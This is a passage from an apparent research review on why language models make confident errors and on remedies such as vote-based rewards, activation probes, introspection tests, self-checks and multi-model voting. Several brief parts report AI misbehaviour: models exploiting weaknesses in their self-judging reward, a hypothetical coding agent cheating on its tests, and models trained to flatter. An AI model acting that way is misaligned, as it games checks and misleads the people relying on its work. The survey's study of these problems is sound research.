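|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

So the same number of errors can be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether they follow a pattern. Majority voting scored 0.997 in this test. A self-certainty reward scored lower, at 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for length, because it favours confident attempts on every problem.

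Majority votes still did worse than true answers as a reward over a full training run. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps with each reward. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 rose by 24 points with votes and 26 with true answers. But the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% after training with votes, compared with 84.5% after training with true answers.

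Training on votes also made the model commit more heavily to wrong majority answers. Wilson and colleagues measured the gap between the average share of samples that agreed with the majority and the share that were right. The gap grew from 9 to 15 points when the model trained on votes, and stayed at 9 to 10 points when it trained on true answers. A training run can end with more confident errors even when its individual updates point in the right direction.

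These results do not contradict the experiments on single problems. A model that trains on one problem at a time has no other problems to offset a wrong label. When it trains on the same 32 problems hundreds of times, small errors on each can accumulate. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail under such repetition, and also when the same misconception affects many problems.

That second condition matters for factual questions, where Ni and colleagues found that models often replace the right name with a better-known one. Votes for such answers might all push the model towards famous names, much as the length rule pushed it towards one kind of answer, and a larger batch would not remove the bias. Wilson and colleagues worked only with mathematics, so this remains untested.

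### Checkable rewards and deployed models

He and colleagues argue that developers should base rewards on something outside the model. A program that runs code or checks a proof stays equally reliable however confident the model becomes, so the reward does not drift during training. To illustrate this, they trained two small Qwen models on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution can be hard to find but takes only one calculation to check.

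One reward was based on the model's certainty. The other was based on the model's judgment, made in a separate step, of whether its expression followed the rules and reached the target. The second reward led to higher accuracy on new puzzles for both models. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit weaknesses in its own judging, but they recovered while the true score kept rising.

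The paper classes this as an external reward, but it is a self-check because the model supplied the verdict. The result shows that self-generated rewards can work when checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem. It also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. Many factual questions can't be checked so easily. If a model misremembers who directed a film, for example, there is no calculation it can do to find the error.

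Reinforcement learning can reverse a mistake if it uses a true answer key. In the first example, where the right answer started at 35%, four idealized rounds of rewarding it would raise it to 97%. But the model can be rewarded for the right answer only if it produces it. At 35%, eight attempts will all miss it only about 3% of the time. After four rounds of training on the wrong majority answer, the right answer is down to 1.6%, and all eight attempts will miss it about 88% of the time. Sharpening a mistake therefore makes it much slower to correct later, even by training on true answers.

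Leading developers have relied heavily on checkable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 made their gains by scaling up training against known answers, according to He and colleagues. Developers also use some self-generated rewards. The same paper cites DeepSeekMath-V2, which earned rewards based on its own verification of its work. All these models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, and it is unclear how much the makers of the newest models use self-generated rewards.

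Finished assistants may also gain less from such training. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding certainty improved instruction-tuned models only a little, because these models were already more certain than base models. Developers therefore have less reason to use these rewards late in training. Larger models might be at greater risk. In both comparisons by He and colleagues, the larger model collapsed sooner, but the models had only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

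*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that checkable rewards also make models severely overconfident, and argues that a reward for correctness alone favours putting all the probability on a single successful answer. But training against an answer key raises confidence in right answers on the problems the key covers, while training on a majority vote raises confidence in whatever the model already preferred.

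## Whether a sign of the error exists inside a model that is certain

A remedy that works from inside a model needs some trace of the mistake, even when the model is certain of its wrong answer. The output often gives none. Huang and colleagues found that agreement among repeated samples barely separates right answers from wrong ones when confidence is at least 95%. But a model processes text through dozens of layers before it answers, and the activations in those layers may hold information that never reaches the output.

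The confidence leading models state can also be a poor guide to whether they are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared stated confidence with correctness in six models, on the narrow task of spotting a teenager's writing. The correlation was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, which were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stated nearly the same confidence every time, averaging 88%.

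### How probes work

To build a probe for correctness, researchers run a model on many questions, record the activations h at one layer, and label each question by whether the model got it right. They then find weights d and a constant b that best predict the labels:

P(right | h) = σ(h · d + b)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model doesn't change. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information related to correctness, but that information may not be the model's assessment of whether its answer is correct. The probe could be detecting that a question is long, or that it belongs to a subject on which the model often makes mistakes.

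In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out such shortcuts. They chose 423 mathematics problems that a model had solved and 423 that it had not, and matched the two groups for topic and length. They tested open-weight models with 4, 8 and 24 billion parameters and read the activations before the model began to answer. A probe correctly identified which group a problem belonged to 54% of the time after the first tenth of the problem, 65% halfway through and 74% at the end, compared with 50% for guessing. More complex probes did no better.

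So these models contained information that partly predicted whether they would succeed, before they wrote anything. That information would not be enough to detect errors reliably. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a probe classifies 75% of both the right and the wrong answers correctly. The probe would flag 75 of the 100 errors, but also 225 right answers. Sanyal and colleagues also compared all solved problems with all unsolved ones. A model may be unsure about many of the problems it fails, and those failures should be easier to predict than confident errors.

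The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of d to the activations on problems where the probe predicted failure:

| Task | Predicted chance of success, before | Predicted chance of success, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 4% | 97% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 11% | 95% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Programming | 8% | 96% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
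| Planning | 15% | 94% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

Steering in the opposite direction on solved problems made no difference to accuracy either. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the model's belief about whether it can solve a problem has no influence on how it solves it. But the jump in the probe's prediction is weak evidence that they changed a belief at all. They steered with the probe's own weights, which raises its score automatically:

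(h + αd) · d + b = (h · d + b) + α|d|²

The direction d may correlate with success without causing it. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether steering made the models sound more confident or decline fewer questions. Steering worked better for Simhi and colleagues, who tested it on facts already stored in their models and corrected up to 22% of errors. Steering the activations can sometimes bring out a stored answer, but there is no reason to expect it to supply a missing skill.

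### When a familiar name passes for knowledge

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model, that helps determine whether the model answers a factual question. The mechanism involves features, which are patterns of activation that respond to particular concepts. A group of features that leads to "I can't answer" is active by default. When the question mentions a person or thing familiar to the model, "known entity" features suppress the default features, and the model answers. Otherwise, the default features stay active and the model declines.

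The researchers suggest that many hallucinations happen when this suppression misfires. A scientist's name may appear thousands of times in a model's training data without the model learning the titles of her papers. The mechanism depends on whether the model recognizes the scientist, not on whether it knows her papers, so when a user asks for a title, the familiar name switches off the default and the model produces a plausible one.

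*Do I Know This Entity?* had earlier found similar features in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made the model refuse questions about things it knew and invent facts about things it didn't. Features from the base model also changed refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training had adapted an existing mechanism for recognising names.

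This account fits what Huang and colleagues found on PopQA, where confident errors were most common for moderately well-known subjects. Their names may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though facts about them are rare in the training text. The account does not explain the errors in *HACK* on facts that a model can recall under another prompt. In those cases, the model correctly treats the subject as known but fails later, when it retrieves or chooses the answer.

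Even a signal from that later stage may not distinguish truth from falsehood. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of error. Some errors draw on real associations with the subject, such as giving a politician's birthplace as the city where she made her career, and others are detached from the subject. Detached errors form distinctive clusters in the activations, so a detector can find them reliably. But a model produces errors based on real associations through much the same recall process as right answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations reflect how a model recalls knowledge, not whether the result is true. Errors on familiar questions are likely to be hard to detect, because the model has many real associations to draw on.

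### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model might learn to recognise its errors if its developers trained it to. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives the right option. They also measured how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

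consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options, and H is their entropy, calculated as for semantic entropy but over options instead of groups of answers. Some invented examples with four options show how the two measures differ:

| Probabilities of options A, B, C, D | Right option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
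| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | A | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The first row shows a confident right answer and the second shows a confident error. The two are equally consistent, so a model can't distinguish them by consistency alone.

Yax and colleagues attached a probe to the last layer of a copy of each model. They trained the probe and a small set of added weights together to predict the original model's accuracy on a question before it answered. They trained each copy on roughly 10,000 or 108,000 questions, depending on the subject, and tested it on topics left out of training. The trained copies could no longer answer questions.

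The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the trained predictions. Some of this improvement may come from using a probe instead of a verbal statement, but the correlation improved for every model and every set of questions.

The trained predictions followed different signals on different subjects. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

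| Test questions | Correlation of prediction with accuracy | Correlation of prediction with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, new category | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is chance level, although its true accuracy was close to zero on many questions. On arithmetic questions, its predictions were almost perfect.

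The researchers attribute the difference to distance from the training questions. The new arithmetic category was easy multiplication, and the model had trained on harder multiplication and easy addition. The new medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were not as similar to anything in the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic faced questions on medicine or academic subjects, their predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the shift from accuracy towards consistency grew with distance from the training questions (a correlation of 0.49).

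The order in which the models learned supports this explanation. On medicine and academic subjects, they first learned to track consistency. With more training, they learned almost perfectly how accurate they were on each training question, but this knowledge did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare the first skill to reading one's own state of mind and the second to an outside observer's knowledge of someone's past results.

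To check whether the probe was only copying the answer probabilities that the last layer was about to produce, they also retrained the models with the probe in the middle of the network, where the average correlation with accuracy was lower, at 0.55. The predictions still followed consistency, but most of their extra accuracy on arithmetic disappeared. Information about how settled the answer is must therefore exist well before the output, but the more accurate predictions on arithmetic seem to depend on later layers.

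In this experiment, "near the training data" means near the questions used to train the predictions, not near the base model's own training text. A medical question can be familiar to the base model and still be unlike any question used to train it to predict its accuracy, so familiarity doesn't ensure a good warning. Developers can expect good warnings mainly on questions like those they have already graded, and grading requires an answer key from outside the model. Damani and colleagues similarly found that rewarding calibrated confidence worked much better on the questions they trained on than on others.

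Models do not seem to build a record of their own results on their own. Variengien found that leading models, despite extensive training on hard tasks, don't know their own version or whether they are the small or large model in their family.

Consistency is still a useful signal on average, because a competent model is usually right when it answers consistently. That is why the predictions on medicine correlated with accuracy at 0.81. But a model also repeats its confident errors consistently, so by this measure they look correct. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

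Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The training rewarded good predictions across all questions, and consistency is already a good guide on most of them, so finding a subtler sign of error would have improved the reward only a little. The researchers also compressed the models to save memory and collected the predictions before the models wrote any answer or reasoning. A larger model that has just written out its reasoning might have more information on which to base its prediction.

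### What introspection experiments say about errors

If a model could observe its own internal state, it might detect that an answer was a guess. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this ability by adding a pattern that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asking whether it detected an injected "thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two older models, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey warns that other details in the models' reports may be invented.

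Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results fall short of introspection. They say an introspective report must depend on internal states in a way nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and must come from a representation of those states, not just from a direct effect of them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could detect injections without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

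Singh and colleagues tested the second point by adding a condition with no injection, in which the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. The researchers conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that models can notice an injection without knowing what was injected.

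Some earlier researchers had asked models to predict labels derived from their own activations, including how strongly they favoured a stored fact over a false statement in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the same labels from only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context. On the stored-fact test, these classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time with Gemma-3-27B, compared with 42% to 48% for the model itself. With Llama-3-70B, they did about as well as the model or slightly better. A probe that seems to find a sign of error inside a model may therefore be detecting an obvious property of the question, such as how well known a name is.

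Three papers offer contrary evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which light additional training let models detect up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model carried a signal of the injection in its inner layers even while its output denied noticing one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models both whether an injection had occurred and where. Its results count against the idea that the injection leads directly to the reported position.

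In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". He finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, but he doesn't think a definite conclusion can be reached.

Even a convincing demonstration that models can detect injected concepts would reveal little about confident errors, because a mistaken belief is part of the model's normal operation, not a disturbance from outside. Detecting anomalies would help only if confident errors looked unusual inside the model, but Okutomi found them almost as stable under small disturbances as confident right answers. *Latent Introspection* supports a narrower conclusion, that a model's denial doesn't prove its activations lack relevant information.

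### What would settle the question

A model that is certain of a wrong answer may contain no sign of the error. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can recover only information that the model contains. When a model gives a deceptive answer, it probably represents the truth somewhere, so a probe has something to look for. But an overconfident model may not represent its own overconfidence, so better tools may not help. There could still be indirect signs, such as weak recall of a rare fact, which a probe could use even if they don't make the model less certain.

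The most direct test would use only answers given with very high confidence, say 95% or more. Researchers would match right and wrong answers for confidence, subject and the popularity of the names involved, then train a probe on some subjects and test it on others. They would also compare the probe with a predictor that is given the question and answer but not the activations. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a similar standard for introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

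If the probe detected errors in new subjects, and clearly outperformed its rival there, confident errors would have an internal sign that developers could use. If it succeeded only in the subjects it was trained on, the warning would depend on an external answer key, as in the arithmetic results of Yax and colleagues. If it did no better than chance in any subject, the internal remedies would have little information to use, although another method might still find a sign that this probe missed.

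The test should also separate errors on facts that a model can recall under another prompt from errors on facts it never learned. Only the first kind could leave a trace of conflict between the stored correct answer and the chosen one, because a model has no correct answer stored for a fact it never learned. Only the companies that make the leading commercial models can run this test on them, because outsiders cannot read the activations.

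## Whether a model can check its own answers

If a model could find its errors by rereading its answers, nobody would need to look for them in its activations. A self-check takes only one or two extra replies (a verdict and sometimes a new answer) and needs no search engine, answer key or second model.

### The case for and against

Checking can be easier than answering. Someone solving a Sudoku may have to try many combinations, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. The same may be true of facts, since people often recognise a name they could not recall. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models do something similar, because once an answer is complete, the model can compare the whole answer with the question.

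One argument against self-checking is that the checker is the same model that made the mistake. If it wrongly associates a film with a famous director, it will probably make the same association when it reviews the answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters check answers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They estimated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. The gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, and more accurate models gained no more than weaker ones. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

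Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept their own answers than other models' answers, and that this preference was stronger on average when the answers were wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Huang, Chen and colleagues, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models that check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suggest that a separate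 check adds little when a model has already checked its work while writing.

But many of these built-in checks don't change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answers that eight reasoning models reached in their chains of thought with their final answers, and concluded that the first answer largely determines the result. The models also rechecked more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

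### The price of false alarms

A self-check can also reject right answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and its check flags 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All answers | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 31% of the 130 flagged answers are wrong. The check is four times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but there are nine times as many right answers. Withholding every flagged answer raises the accuracy of the answers users see from 90% to 93%. Users lose 90 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones, and they still see the 60 wrong answers that the check didn't flag. Okutomi's abstention gate similarly reduced confident errors largely by answering fewer questions.

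The system could ask the model to revise the flagged answers instead. Accuracy then rises only if the model corrects flagged wrong answers at more than 2.25 times the rate at which it changes flagged right answers to wrong ones. False alarms also matter more as a model becomes more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same check would flag 8 wrong answers and 98 right ones.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for what happens when a model revises every answer:

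change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here, a is the initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B started with 89% accuracy. Revision fixed 35% of its wrong answers (122) but spoiled 5.4% of its right ones (159).

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models with up to 123 billion parameters. When models revised their answers, accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on judging whether correlations support a causal claim. Some gains were large, including one from 56% to 84% on the causal questions. Self-correction can work without outside help, but it is unreliable. All five instructions compared on the reading questions lowered average accuracy, and pushing models harder to change their answers lowered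 it more.

One remedy is a classifier that decides from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 81% without revision, 72% when it revised every answer, and 86% when it revised only the answers the classifier selected. Training the classifier requires answers marked right or wrong. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records are not enough to confirm that every test was independent of the training data.

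### Which errors a model catches

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model reviewing its own answers raised few false alarms but missed most errors. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. When it reviewed its answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers, it would therefore flag about 78 of the 245 errors and 15 of the 755 right answers. Its second attempts raised accuracy to 79.2%. The model always chose the most likely next token, so the improvement did not come from random sampling.

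Stated confidence was much higher for the errors the model missed than for those it caught, which suggests that the check mostly found mistakes the model had already rated as uncertain. Output probability, however, did not predict which wrong answers the model would flag (AUROC 0.48), so errors with a high output probability were not especially likely to be missed. These comparisons cover wrong answers at all levels of confidence, so they do not show how many errors made with at least 95% confidence a self-check would catch.

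A probe on the model's activations just after its answer, before it was asked to check, could predict which errors the model would flag (AUROC 0.96). But the probe predicted the model's verdict rather than whether the answer was true, so it could also miss errors that the model would approve. Even when the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time.

The errors that stronger models still make may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested models on 500 mathematics problems each. GPT-3.5, which got 66% right, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model that got 94% right corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. The evidence is thin, because the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and corrected about 5.

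### An ability that models often fail to use

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because nothing prompts it to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a wrong statement such as "1 + 1 is 3" appeared in the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the statement was part of the user's message. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error is in the model's own text:

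blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

On school mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. The blind spot is the relative drop between these two rates, here 1 − 65.5/97.4, or about 33%. Averaged over three sets of questions, it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 64.5% for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

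Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open-weight models' blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows their average accuracy:

| Type of error | In the model's text | In the model's text, followed by "Wait" | In the user's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| Planted in school mathematics | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Made by language models in harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

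"Wait" says nothing about how to solve the problem, and neither does moving the error to the user's message. If either change leads a model to the right answer, the model already had the ability to correct the error but did not use it. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues likewise reduced overconfidence by presenting a model's answer as the user's.)

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. In the ordinary training datasets Tsui examined, a typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large reasoning datasets, typical examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on just 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

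Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark does not measure how often "Wait" might make a model abandon a right answer. The errors also did not come from the models being tested, which might never have made them. When Tsui showed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters real mistakes of their own as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%, perhaps because they did not know enough to correct the rest.

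*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* tested whether models recover from an error partway through their reasoning. Seven models each began solving a problem, another model altered the text, for example by moving a decimal point, and the first model then continued. These are results for five of them on school mathematics:

| Model | Accuracy without alteration | Accuracy after alteration |
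|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Larger models and reasoning models recovered more often. QwQ's accuracy dropped to 24% when the altered text came from a different model, apparently because its checking depended on its own writing style.

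Some planted errors were also easy to spot. In one problem about overtime pay, the altered text used a rate of 1.5 times normal pay, and Llama 3.3 detected that the rate in the question was 1.2. A question about who directed a film contains no similar detail that would reveal a wrong answer.

Neither experiment sorted errors by confidence. Planted errors are a poor substitute for confident ones, because a confident error is the continuation to which the model itself gives the highest probability. The altered-reasoning paper suggests planting wrong continuations that the model rates as highly probable, which would better test whether it can recover from confident errors.

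### Training a model to check itself

If models lack practice at checking, training could provide it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen2.5 models attempt each mathematics problem eight times. A program marked the attempts against an answer key. Each model then judged whether selected attempts were right, and was rewarded for correct verdicts but not for solving problems. Half of the selected attempts were right and half were wrong, so a model could not do well by approving everything.

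The researchers compared this with ordinary training, which rewards right solutions, and with a version that alternated between the two. The table shows average results on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Accuracy, alternating | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
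| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and their answers were much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge also recovered from planted errors more often than the version trained to solve problems.

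Training to judge solutions produced better judges than training to solve problems, but the advantage was smaller for the larger model. On solutions written by another model, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave correct verdicts 62.3% of the time after training to judge and 46.0% after training to solve. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 69.5% and 68.8%. It is therefore unclear whether training to judge would make a leading model a better checker.

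Chen and colleagues also tested errors of every kind rather than only confident ones. Their method discards any problem on which all eight attempts were wrong, because they considered such problems too hard to be useful. If a model gives the same wrong answer all eight times, that mistake never becomes a training example. Training also requires an answer key, though the finished model can check its work without one.

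### Self-monitoring and alignment

In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Seth Herd (2026) argues that better self-monitoring would also help with alignment, which means making AI systems act on the goals and values people intend. He uses "metacognitive skills" to mean habits such as noticing uncertainty, looking for counterarguments and deciding when to double-check. Like Tsui, he thinks models have more of this ability than they use. He cites a comparison of human and model reasoning in which people spent more time thinking about how to approach a problem, while models often repeated checks they had already made.

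One benefit would be to alignment research, which developers plan to use AI for. Herd worries less about deliberate sabotage than about "slop", persuasive but mistaken work that tired or hurried people accept. A model that tracked which claims depend on which others and flagged weak steps could help researchers find where they actually disagree.

Herd also expects self-monitoring to make a system's behaviour more consistent. For example, a coding agent about to cheat on its tests might notice that cheating conflicts with most of its training and instructions, and stop. Self-monitoring could therefore catch occasional lapses in a system whose goals are mostly good. But Herd acknowledges that the same skills would make a badly aligned system more consistently misaligned, and could hide problems from its developers. They would also make AI more capable, perhaps faster than they make it safer.

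Herd's argument depends on which mistakes self-monitoring catches. The trivia results suggest that self-monitoring would help more with low-confidence conclusions than with high-confidence ones, and a flawed argument about alignment could be either. One commenter on his essay objected that training often rewards models for pleasing people, so better self-monitoring might reduce slop in code but do little for conversation. Herd agreed that the incentive to flatter would remain, but expected correct answers to matter more as AI takes on more work.

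## Whether dissent among copies or models helps

A model that reviews its own answers mostly misses the errors it is confident about, so developers have looked for ways to get a second opinion. The simplest is to sample one model repeatedly and take the most frequent answer. Another is to use a critic, a copy of the model told to find fault. In a debate, several copies answer separately, read each other's answers and answer again, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. In an ensemble, separately trained models answer the same question.

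### When voting works

The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. For a question with two possible answers and an odd number n of voters, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

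P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. With eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 8% of the time. If the voters all make identical errors, the majority is exactly as accurate as one voter.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without an outright majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that enough samples will almost always elect the right answer if it is the model's most probable one, even by a small margin. By the same logic, they will elect a wrong answer that is slightly more probable. (Training on these votes causes the sharpening described earlier.)

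A model's overall accuracy therefore doesn't tell us whether voting will help. If a model with 60% accuracy is right in 60% of its samples on every question, a majority vote among eleven samples raises its accuracy to 75%. But voting changes nothing if the model is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, as it is when its errors are confident.

### How independent the votes are

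A model can give the same answer almost every time it is asked and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question in each run. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. That shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate.

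These questions are hard, so the error rate is higher than in everyday use. Some of the agreement also came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options, so shuffling the options could expose errors that resampling alone misses. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

Models from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

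effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On 1,000 sentence pairs φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, but would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other collections the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

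Voting still has some value. The panel beat the nine models' average of 67.5%, and a developer without an answer key may not know which model is best. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a vote can miss many answers that individual models get right. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

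Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that choosing two models from different families only slightly lowered the rate at which both accepted the same false claim, from 9.8% to 8.9%.

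### What debate adds to a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote among five copies of a model. These are average accuracies on seven tests:

| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Most of Qwen's advantage from voting came from the arithmetic and school mathematics tests. On the other five tests, at least one of the nine forms of debate beat the vote, but by less than 3 points. For Llama, the vote beat every form of debate on five of the seven tests.

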